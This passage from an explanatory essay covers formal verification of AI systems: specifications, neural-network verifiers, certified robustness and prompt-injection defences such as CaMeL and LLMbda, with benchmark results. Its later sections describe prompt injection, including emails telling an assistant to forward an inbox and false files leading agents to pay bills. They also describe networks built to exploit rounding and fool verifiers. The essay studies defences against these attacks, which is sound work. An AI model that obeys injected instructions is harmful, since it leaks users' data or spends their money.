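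Real failures often combine several of these. The A320's proxy, for example, worked for ordinary landings but failed in a strong tailwind on a wet runway, so one could also say the engineers had the wrong model of the environment.

The sources call for different remedies. Reviewers can look for missing cases, better sensors can improve a proxy, and experience in the field can correct a model. None of these helps when people want different things, because somebody then has to decide whose intent counts, and that decision cannot be made by proof.

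### Specifications written by language models

Now that AI can write both programs and proofs, researchers are trying to have it write the specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys this work. One difficulty is that ordinary language can be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A language model will typically write one that keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal specification would settle the question if it expressed what the user meant and not the model's guess.

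Weak specifications can look convincing. The language model GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required that every number in the result appear in both lists and that no number appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required every shared number to appear in the result.

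An automatic test exposed the mistake. It starts from examples with known answers, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose common elements are 2 and 3. A good specification accepts the right answer. The test then substitutes wrong answers and measures what fraction the specification rejects. The specification above accepts an empty list for this example, so it is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues looked for weak specifications by damaging the program. This method damages only the answers, so engineers can use it before any program exists. However, somebody has to supply the right answers and think of plausible wrong ones.

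Lahiri reports that such tests uncovered three wrongly rated specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed. The survey gives no overall rate of weak or wrong specifications, and most of its evidence comes from small benchmark problems. On a collection of real bugs in Java programs, conditions written by language models caught only about one bug in eight, though these included some that an older automatic method had missed.

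Asking the user seems to help considerably. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then shows the user a concrete example, and the user says whether the result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, but the result is plausible because people can often recognise a wrong answer before they can state the rule it breaks. The method still requires the user to recognise the right answer.

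### Why values are harder to specify than "on the ground"

After the Warsaw accident, nobody disputed what the lock was for. Flight recorders showed when each landing gear had touched down, so the investigators could compare the coded rule with the facts. No instrument can measure whether a system meets a requirement such as "treat people fairly", and people disagree about what fairness is.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than a shortage of data, and gives three reasons. One comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. A person's recorded preference for one AI answer over another looks the same whether it comes from a moral conviction, a passing whim or a misreading of the question.

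Another reason comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function requires one, because it gives every outcome a single number. An engineer can have a system keep several separate scores instead, but the system still has to weigh them against each other to choose an action.

Spizzirri's remaining reason is that AI systems change the world that a specification describes. Suppose developers require an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. After months of friendly conversation, users may approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the written rule, but users' approval has become a poor sign that they chose freely.

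These arguments apply to what Spizzirri calls closed specifications, which people no longer revise in response to what the system does. Spizzirri accepts that they are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, but recommends continuing revision for more autonomous systems. Revision raises another problem, because someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

The main opposing view is that a specification can be useful without being complete. Lahiri makes this case for software, where even a few tests prevent errors when they cover the points most likely to be misunderstood. The same reasoning partly applies to values. People who cannot agree on how to weigh liberty against equality can still agree that an AI system must not poison a city's water supply, since that prohibition does not require ranking their other values. Hume's point also seems too strong if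 it rules out learning values from behaviour, because children learn much about right and wrong by watching other people.

Spizzirri's case is therefore strong against a complete and permanent formula for human values, but much weaker against a short list of prohibitions. Even a short list needs definitions, though, and "poison" is harder to define than "on the ground", which engineers defined wrongly. The A320 also met the gap in its definition by accident, in unusual weather, whereas a system that optimises a written objective, as in LeCun's proposal for hard-wired objectives, may search for such gaps.

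## Neural networks with limits checked or built in

The A320's lock followed a rule that engineers had written down, so the investigators could read it and find the fault. A neural network's rule is spread across thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can find a fault by reading them. Researchers can still prove that a network's outputs stay within stated limits, either by checking the finished network or by building the limits into its architecture before training, as with the range of the car network's marks.

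### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any distance and any angle, so even that many tests leave some inputs untested.

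Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It puts out five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (carry on as before) and one for each of four turns: weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Between its inputs and outputs, the network has 300 units called ReLUs, in six layers. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise.

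In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled. One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As inequalities, whenever

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

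the scores $s$ must satisfy

$$s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_{\text{weak left}},\, s_{\text{strong left}},\, s_{\text{weak right}},\, s_{\text{strong right}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $\theta$ is the direction of the other aircraft and $\psi$ is its heading relative to this one, both in radians. The speeds $v$ are in feet per second.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the first set of conditions and breaks the second. If none exists, the property holds. The search is hard because each ReLU can be either on (passing its total along) or off (giving 0). If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would reduce to linear formulas, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, could settle the question for those states. 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits, but Reluplex avoids trying most of them.

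1. It treats each ReLU's total and its output as two separate numbers, and finds values that satisfy all the linear inequalities.
2. If a ReLU's two numbers don't match, say a total of −2 and an output of 3, it changes one of them and repairs whatever this upsets elsewhere.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is on and another where it is off, and works on each.
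4. Along the way it narrows the range that each total can take. A ReLU whose total must lie between 2 and 9 is always on, so it never needs a split.

The fourth step saves the most work. After the program split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the narrowed ranges often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

The head-on property held for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested it on. The proofs took a total of just under eight hours and about 52,000 splits, around 1,200 per network. Other properties were harder to prove. One about slow, distant aircraft took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on another four.

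Reluplex also found violations. One network sometimes did not match the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is slow and far away, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so in that case the specification was too strict.

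The head-on property has the opposite weakness. At the speeds it specifies, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second, so a network could satisfy the property and still warn far too late.

### The scale of verification in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools attempted 3,618 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Three tools solved all 186 tasks on the ACAS Xu networks, with less than two minutes allowed for each. In 2017, Reluplex had run out of time on one of these tasks, which was to determine whether a certain network ever advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is at a very different height. The network does, and α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, found an example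 in under half a second.

α,β-CROWN pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates a lower and an upper bound for every unit. Graphics chips can do this for many units in parallel. If the bounds on the output are too loose to decide the question, the tool splits it into cases, much as Reluplex does. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

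The largest network had 138 million weights and recognised objects in photographs. In all 18 tasks on this network, α,β-CROWN proved that small changes to the pixels could not change the network's answer. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. In one set of 200 tasks on two small transformers that classify pictures, each with fewer than 80,000 weights, α,β-CROWN settled only 123.

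A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. It may be right, but the designers of these tasks had removed most of the pictures that have counterexamples, and they warn that the tasks may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier.

Verifiers have bugs of their own, so they belong to the trusted base. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, vibecheck, which an AI model wrote in two months under human direction, gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so people would no longer have to trust the verifier.

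### Outputs that never fall as an input rises

A limit built into a network's architecture still holds after developers retrain the network, whereas a proof about one set of weights no longer applies. For example, the buyer of a used car wanted to be sure that more rust never raises a car's score, and engineers can design the network so that this is true for all weights.

Let $x$ measure how free of rust the car is. A unit in the first layer computes

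$$h = \sigma(wx + c),$$

where $c$ collects everything that doesn't depend on rust and $\sigma$ is an activation function, the simple fixed function that each unit applies to its total. Suppose that $w$ is never negative and that $\sigma$ never decreases. If $x$ rises, $wx$ cannot fall, so $h$ cannot fall either. A unit in the next layer adds up several such values of $h$. If its weights are also non-negative, its total cannot fall, and the same argument carries through every later layer to the final mark. The clipping rule at the end never decreases either, so it preserves the property.

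The program can keep the weights non-negative by storing a number $u$, which training can set to any value, and using $u^2$ as the weight. The restriction applies only to paths that start from the rust measurement, so the mileage and brake inputs can first pass through an ordinary network with weights of either sign.

This guarantee limits what the network can learn. If all the units are ReLUs, the number that enters the final clipping rule can only curve upwards as $x$ rises. Each patch of rust must then lower that number at least as much as the next one does. Such a network can't learn that a little rust hardly matters while a lot of it ruins the car, unless the clipping happens to produce that pattern. S-shaped activation functions avoid this problem.

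### A limit on how fast the output can change

Many image-recognition networks change their answer after alterations to a picture that people can hardly see. Engineers can rule this out for small alterations by limiting how strongly the network reacts to its input. A network $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. With $L = 1$, the list of output scores never moves further than the input did. Engineers can ensure this by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a distance. ReLUs never stretch distances, and the constants of successive layers multiply, so a chain of layers with constant 1 also has constant 1.

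Suppose the network gives the label with the highest score, and let the margin $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The answer can change only if some rival score $f_i$ catches up with the winning score $f_y$. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the whole list of scores moves, so

$$f_y(x') - f_i(x') \;\ge\; m - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x' - x\|.$$

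The right-hand side is positive whenever

$$\|x' - x\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

and no smaller change to the input can alter the answer. This distance is called the certified radius. With $m = 1$ and $L = 1$ it is about 0.71. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the most efficient way to close the gap, in which the winning score falls by 0.5 and the rival rises by 0.5. The list of scores then moves $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, which is again about 0.71.

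A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 0.71, someone could change one number by 0.71, or change all of them equally by only about 0.013, which is roughly 3 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Only the Lipschitz constant $L$ holds for all weights. The margin depends on training, and untrained weights may give margins close to zero. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture "cat" can have a Lipschitz constant of 0, in which case no change to the picture will alter its answer.

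### Moving an answer into the allowed region

The limits so far restrict how outputs respond to inputs. A projection layer restricts the output itself, by replacing any forbidden answer with the nearest allowed one. Suppose a network decides how much two power stations should produce, and the line they share can carry 100 megawatts. If the network proposes 70 and 50, the total is 20 too high. The nearest allowed answer takes 10 from each, which gives 60 and 40. For any limit of the form $a \cdot y \le b$, the layer computes

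$$y' = y - \frac{\max(0,\; a\cdot y - b)}{\|a\|^2}\,a,$$

which leaves allowed answers alone and moves the others straight to the boundary.

Curved limits are harder to enforce because they often have no such formula. HardNet++, the 2026 method by Goertzen and colleagues, therefore applies repeated corrections. The simplest such procedure replaces the curved boundary with a straight one near the current answer, moves the answer there, and repeats. Suppose a drone may fly at no more than 5 metres per second, and its network proposes 6 eastwards and 8 northwards, a speed of 10. The first correction brings the speed down to 6.25, the second to about 5.13 and the third to about 5.002. Further corrections bring the speed as close to 5 as needed, but it stays slightly above 5, so methods like this can guarantee the limit only within some tolerance. Engineers could instead halve both numbers here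 to get exactly 5, but many limits, such as those on the flow of electricity through a grid, have no such shortcut.

The nearest allowed answer isn't necessarily a good one. If the network's estimate of a city's power needs is badly wrong, the layer will still output a plan within the line's capacity, but the city may lose power.

### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

Engineers can also train networks so that their answers are easier to prove stable. This training reduces accuracy, as shown by the figures that Ladner and colleagues report for some of the best such networks. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label.

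| Pictures | Allowed change to each colour value | Correct | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Networks protected against changes of 8 steps, which a person would barely notice, are almost 40 percentage points less accurate, and the guarantee holds for only about a third of the pictures.

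Some of the loss may come from the checking rather than the networks. A wider version of the first network labelled slightly more pictures correctly (85.4%), but the provable share fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures, compared with 7% for the narrower network, so the wider network may well be just as stable even though nobody has been able to prove it.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

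All these proofs have the same weakness as the one about the car network's range limit. They are mostly about real numbers, which computers have to round. Reluplex itself used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

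Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, systematically searched for and found inputs on which a network violated a property that a verifier had supposedly proved. These inputs were variations on artificial pictures. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found violations for unaltered test pictures, where changing the picture by less than the certified radius still changed the network's answer.

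A more careful verifier can allow for its own rounding. According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, this is not enough, because the network will also run on a computer that rounds. In the common single-precision format, a computer cannot store the number 16,777,217, so it calculates

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0.$$

In double precision the result is 1. It is also 1 in single precision if the computer does the subtraction first. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

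An attacker can build a network around such a sum, so that the network behaves well when the result is 1 and gives wrong answers when the result is 0. A proof about the real-number network then covers only the good behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind that fooled every verifier they tested.

Their attack requires someone to design the network's weights and know which machine it will run on, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a sum. For an honestly trained network, rounding matters mostly when the network comes close to violating a guarantee. Engineers can leave a safety margin for this if they can bound the rounding error on every machine they plan to use. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

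The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a rule, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, these near misses have not counted against another tool's proof. The organisers run every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and they concede that borderline cases might come out differently on another version.

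### Properties without a formula

Every property so far is a formula relating the numbers that go into a network to the numbers that come out. The main limit is that nobody has such a formula for "is honest" or "harms no one", and better arithmetic would not provide one.

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition comes fairly close to a property that matters for chatbots. It includes a small network meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The designers took a question of this kind, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and had a language model turn each version into 30 numbers, which define a point in 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box that contains all these points. The property holds if the network recognises every point in the box as such a question.

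The tasks also include a similar network for medical questions. Across both networks, the best tools proved the property for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. A proof covers only the box, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns words into numbers, and recognising the question doesn't ensure a truthful answer.

Computer vision has the same difficulty, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and co-authors reply that engineers should start by specifying the whole system rather than the network. For example, engineers can state exactly that a car with automatic emergency braking should keep a minimum distance from every object. They can then work out which of the network's mistakes would lead to a crash, without defining a pedestrian for it. A car that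 travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The network can miss a pedestrian at 80 metres without causing harm if it detects them at 50 metres, but if it detects nothing until 20 metres, the car cannot stop in time.

This is a good reply for systems whose purpose is physical, and it already works on a small scale. Twelve of the competition's tasks combined a network with a model of the system it helps to control, and the tools had to determine whether the system would always stay within safe limits. The best tools proved that six would and showed that the other six could leave them. But these systems had only two to six variables, and a city street has far more. Seshia and co-authors point out that if a proof has to allow for everything other drivers might do, an accident may always be possible. They therefore recommend assigning probabilities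 to other drivers' behaviour. They also recommend checks while the car is running, because some situations will always lie outside any proof. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI apply the same idea to much more capable systems, which need larger models of the world.

Considering the whole system instead of just the network helps much less with honesty than with keeping a car away from pedestrians. Instruments can measure the car's distance from a pedestrian regardless of how the network represents pedestrians. The system around a chatbot includes the user, and the requirement would be something like "the user does not come away with a false belief because of what the chatbot said". Writing that as an inequality would require a measure of what the user believes and a reliable record of what is true.

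## Rules enforced outside the model by shields and CaMeL

A layer that clips or corrects a network's output deals with one output at a time. But an AI agent takes many actions in a row, and steps that are harmless alone can do damage together. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but an email sent after reading the file could leak its contents outside the company. An enforcement layer outside the model can keep a record of earlier steps and block the email. Computer scientists worked out what such a layer can guarantee long before AI agents of this kind existed.

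### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system security checks work this way. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event never happens. The proof starts from the limited information available to a monitor.

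1. It sees one run of the program. The rule must therefore judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that the program might have produced.
2. It does not know the future. Suppose a run breaks the rule now, but a later step would put things right. The program might stop before that step, so the monitor has to forbid the unfinished run.
3. It has to intervene at some definite moment, so every forbidden run must break the rule after a finite number of steps.

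A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors cannot enforce a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

The rule about files and emails needs a monitor with only two states. It starts in a state where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message. The monitor doesn't depend on how the program works, so the rule would hold for any AI model. But Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and engineers have to find them all.

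Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "no user waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent a violation, but the user still doesn't get a printout. Later researchers added this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

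Other monitors can edit a run by suppressing an action or inserting one. For example, a rule might require a shop to receive payment for every parcel it ships. The rule allows shipping before payment but not shipping without payment, so a halting monitor has to forbid the shop from ever shipping first. An editing monitor can hold the shipping order back until payment arrives, then release both. Every run visible from outside then obeys the rule, even though the rule is not a safety property. Editing monitors can therefore enforce strictly more rules than halting ones. The method works only for actions that can be delayed, and the monitor cannot force the customer to pay.

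### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It may discover that an action is disastrous only by trying it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a monitor, called a shield, that prevents such actions during and after training.

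The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how. The agent controls the inflow valve and has to learn which levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second.

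The shield must act before the tank is full, because by then it may be too late to close the valve. If the valve must stay open for one more second and nobody draws any water, the level can rise by 2 litres, so it must now be at most 98. The limit is 96 with two seconds to go and 94 with three, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. While the valve is closed, the tank can lose up to 1 litre a second for three seconds, so the shield also forbids closing the valve below 3 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues arrive at 93 and 4 because their specification also rules out a level of exactly 100 or 0.

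In more complicated cases, a program finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It first crosses out every state that breaks the rule. It then crosses out every state from which the environment could force the agent into one already crossed out, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any state that remains, the agent has at least one safe action. The game for the tank has 602 states.

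Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the rule whatever the agent has learned and interferes no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the engineers' model could then bring about a violation, whatever the agent did next.

Engineers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always corrects them. The guarantee therefore applies only to the agent and shield together, and if someone removes the shield after training, the agent may well do something unsafe, such as flood the building.

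The guarantee also depends on the model of the tank being accurate. If the real valve can let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 94 litres can bring the tank to 103, and the guarantee is void. The mathematics doesn't help here, because the game counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

Newer methods have not removed this dependence. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) finds that current ways of verifying agents while they learn, including probabilistic shields, either still need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety or fail to scale to large problems. Delgrange proposes that agents learn the model themselves and track how far to trust each part of it. For example, a warehouse delivery robot might discover a shortcut that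 its model predicts to be safe, although it has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier should then mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. This is a research agenda and not yet a working system, and plans for guaranteed safe AI need models that cover far more than a warehouse.

### One email request in CaMeL

Prompt injection is a fairly clearly structured danger for an assistant that reads email and operates a company's software. An attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's whole inbox. A language model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions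 in one part of that stream but not in the rest. A filter that recognises 99% of attacks is not good enough, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

In 2023 Willison suggested dividing the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools, such as a program that sends email, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a system called CaMeL, adding an interpreter that runs a program line by line and tracks where each value came from.

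Suppose a user asks the assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob of tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees this request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it. The privileged model does not see it.
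3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address. It labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
4. Before anything goes out, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which might be "send only to recipients the user trusts". If the address is on the user's list, Bob gets the reminder. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

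An instruction in the email to forward the inbox has no effect because no line of the program forwards anything. A malicious email might still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Willison's original design did not address this risk, but the policy in step 4 does.

The first of these protections needs no policy. Untrusted text can change the values a program handles, but it cannot add steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the program accepts an invitation when the afternoon is free and declines it otherwise, a false calendar entry can change the reply.

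### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 everyday tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel with a set of planted attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) gives results for CaMeL with GPT-4o mini, a small, old model.

| AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 63.5% | 30.0% |
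| Tasks completed under attack | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Successful attacks | 30.7% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there were no attacks, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. These figures come from the developers of a rival defence, though other tests also show a large drop in completed tasks.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran the 97 tasks without attacks on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. In another 22, the program ran but did not do what the user asked. In most of the other 26, a policy blocked the program.

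Better models affect the two kinds of failure differently. Bad programs are partly due to a model's lack of skill. The privileged model must plan every step before it sees any data, so it has to anticipate, for example, that the document Bob wants may be in a different folder. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

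A better program may not help if the policy forbids what the task requires. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With policies on, each model completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies by a different technique, also completed fewer messaging tasks with policies on, 8 of 21 instead of 15. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks involve information flows that no secure policy would permit. If they are right, some of these failures result from what users ask for, and no defence of this type can prevent them.

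### Checking the whole program before it runs

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that watch a run as it happens. Unlike such a monitor, CaMeL has the complete program before its first step. Nikolaou and colleagues use this to check rules that CaMeL's policies cannot express.

A system called CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of states and possible steps. A model checker then tests every path through the diagram against a list of rules. One rule for an agent in a cybersecurity team is that every incident ticket it opens must eventually be resolved or passed on to specialists. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program could not enforce it. The model checker can, because it covers every path the program could take. If a rule fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model can repair the program before any tool has acted.

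The researchers wrote seven rules for this setting and seven faulty programs, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They deliberately chose rules beyond CaMeL's reach, so the comparison does not show how often such rules matter in practice.

Checking programs in advance also has limits. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that can't be determined from the program alone, such as who can read a shared file when the agent opens it. The checker also assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some programs that would not have violated a policy. A program can also pass the check for the ticket rule and still leave the intruder in the network, because the check shows only that every path contains a step that closes the ticket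 or passes it on.

### Why a protected agent can belong to an unprotected team

Schneider showed that several monitors on a single program together enforce all their rules, but guarantees about separate agents do not combine in this way. In a team, one agent often instructs another, as a user would. If the first agent includes text from a web page in its instructions, the second receives untrusted text as though it came from someone it should obey. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every team with an untrusted source of data has some task in which this can happen, even if CaMeL protects each member.

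Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, performance was 3.2 percentage points lower with the new rules than with ordinary CaMeL.

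One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on this, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Multi-CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model's resistance, but the proof assumes that each agent takes instructions from only one other agent and that the interpreter detects every case in which a value depends on untrusted data.

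### Noninterference

That last assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a value can depend on an email without containing any of its words. For example, a program might set a meeting's length to 30 or 60 minutes according to what the email says. In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a general definition of independence, called noninterference.

Suppose some of a program's inputs are secret and some of its outputs are public. Write $x \sim x'$ if two sets of inputs differ only in their secret parts, and $P(x)$ for the public outputs that the program produces from $x$. The program satisfies noninterference if

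$$x \sim x' \;\Longrightarrow\; P(x) = P(x').$$

Someone who sees only the public outputs then learns nothing about the secrets. The same definition applies to prompt injection if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing an untrusted email must not change any output the system labels as trusted.

Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on several runs at once. For example, a program might print "yes" when the secret is 1. That output reveals nothing if the program prints "yes" whatever the secret is, but it reveals the secret if the program prints "no" when the secret is 0. The run is identical in both cases, so a monitor watching it cannot distinguish them. Since no run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, noninterference is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It is therefore not a safety property, and no halting monitor can enforce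 it exactly.

Halting a program can even create a leak. Suppose a program prints "yes" or "no" at random, without using the secret. If a monitor stops it whenever the secret is 0 and the word is "yes", anyone who sees "yes" learns that the secret is 1. Halting could not violate a safety property in this way, because removing runs never breaks one.

Practical systems get around this by enforcing a stricter rule that implies noninterference. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is a crude example. If it covers every channel, nothing from the file can get out, but messages unrelated to the file are blocked too. Rules of this kind inevitably block some harmless actions, which probably explains part of the loss of usefulness under CaMeL's policies.

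Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents in which every value carries a label and every step updates the labels. They proved that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that an AI model writes while the agent is running. A proof checker confirmed the result. The interpreter described in the proof is the one that runs the agent and calls the model.

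Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. It also allows a difference in whether the program ever finishes, provided that the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, summed over all outcomes, is no more than 1.

| The agent's trusted decision | Accept | Decline | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Changed email | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
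| Larger of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

Here the sum is exactly 1, so the change is just within the limit. The unfinished runs could account for the whole change. If the agent always finishes, the two emails must lead to exactly the same probabilities.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers described proving one as important future work. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks information. They found another gap in the surrounding ordinary code, which does no tracking. Such connecting code was also the main weak point of the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

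### Permitted actions and what they are for

The agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the file was false. The agent could do this task only because LLMbda lets a program declare an untrusted value trusted. Without that option, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't pay genuine bills described in files.

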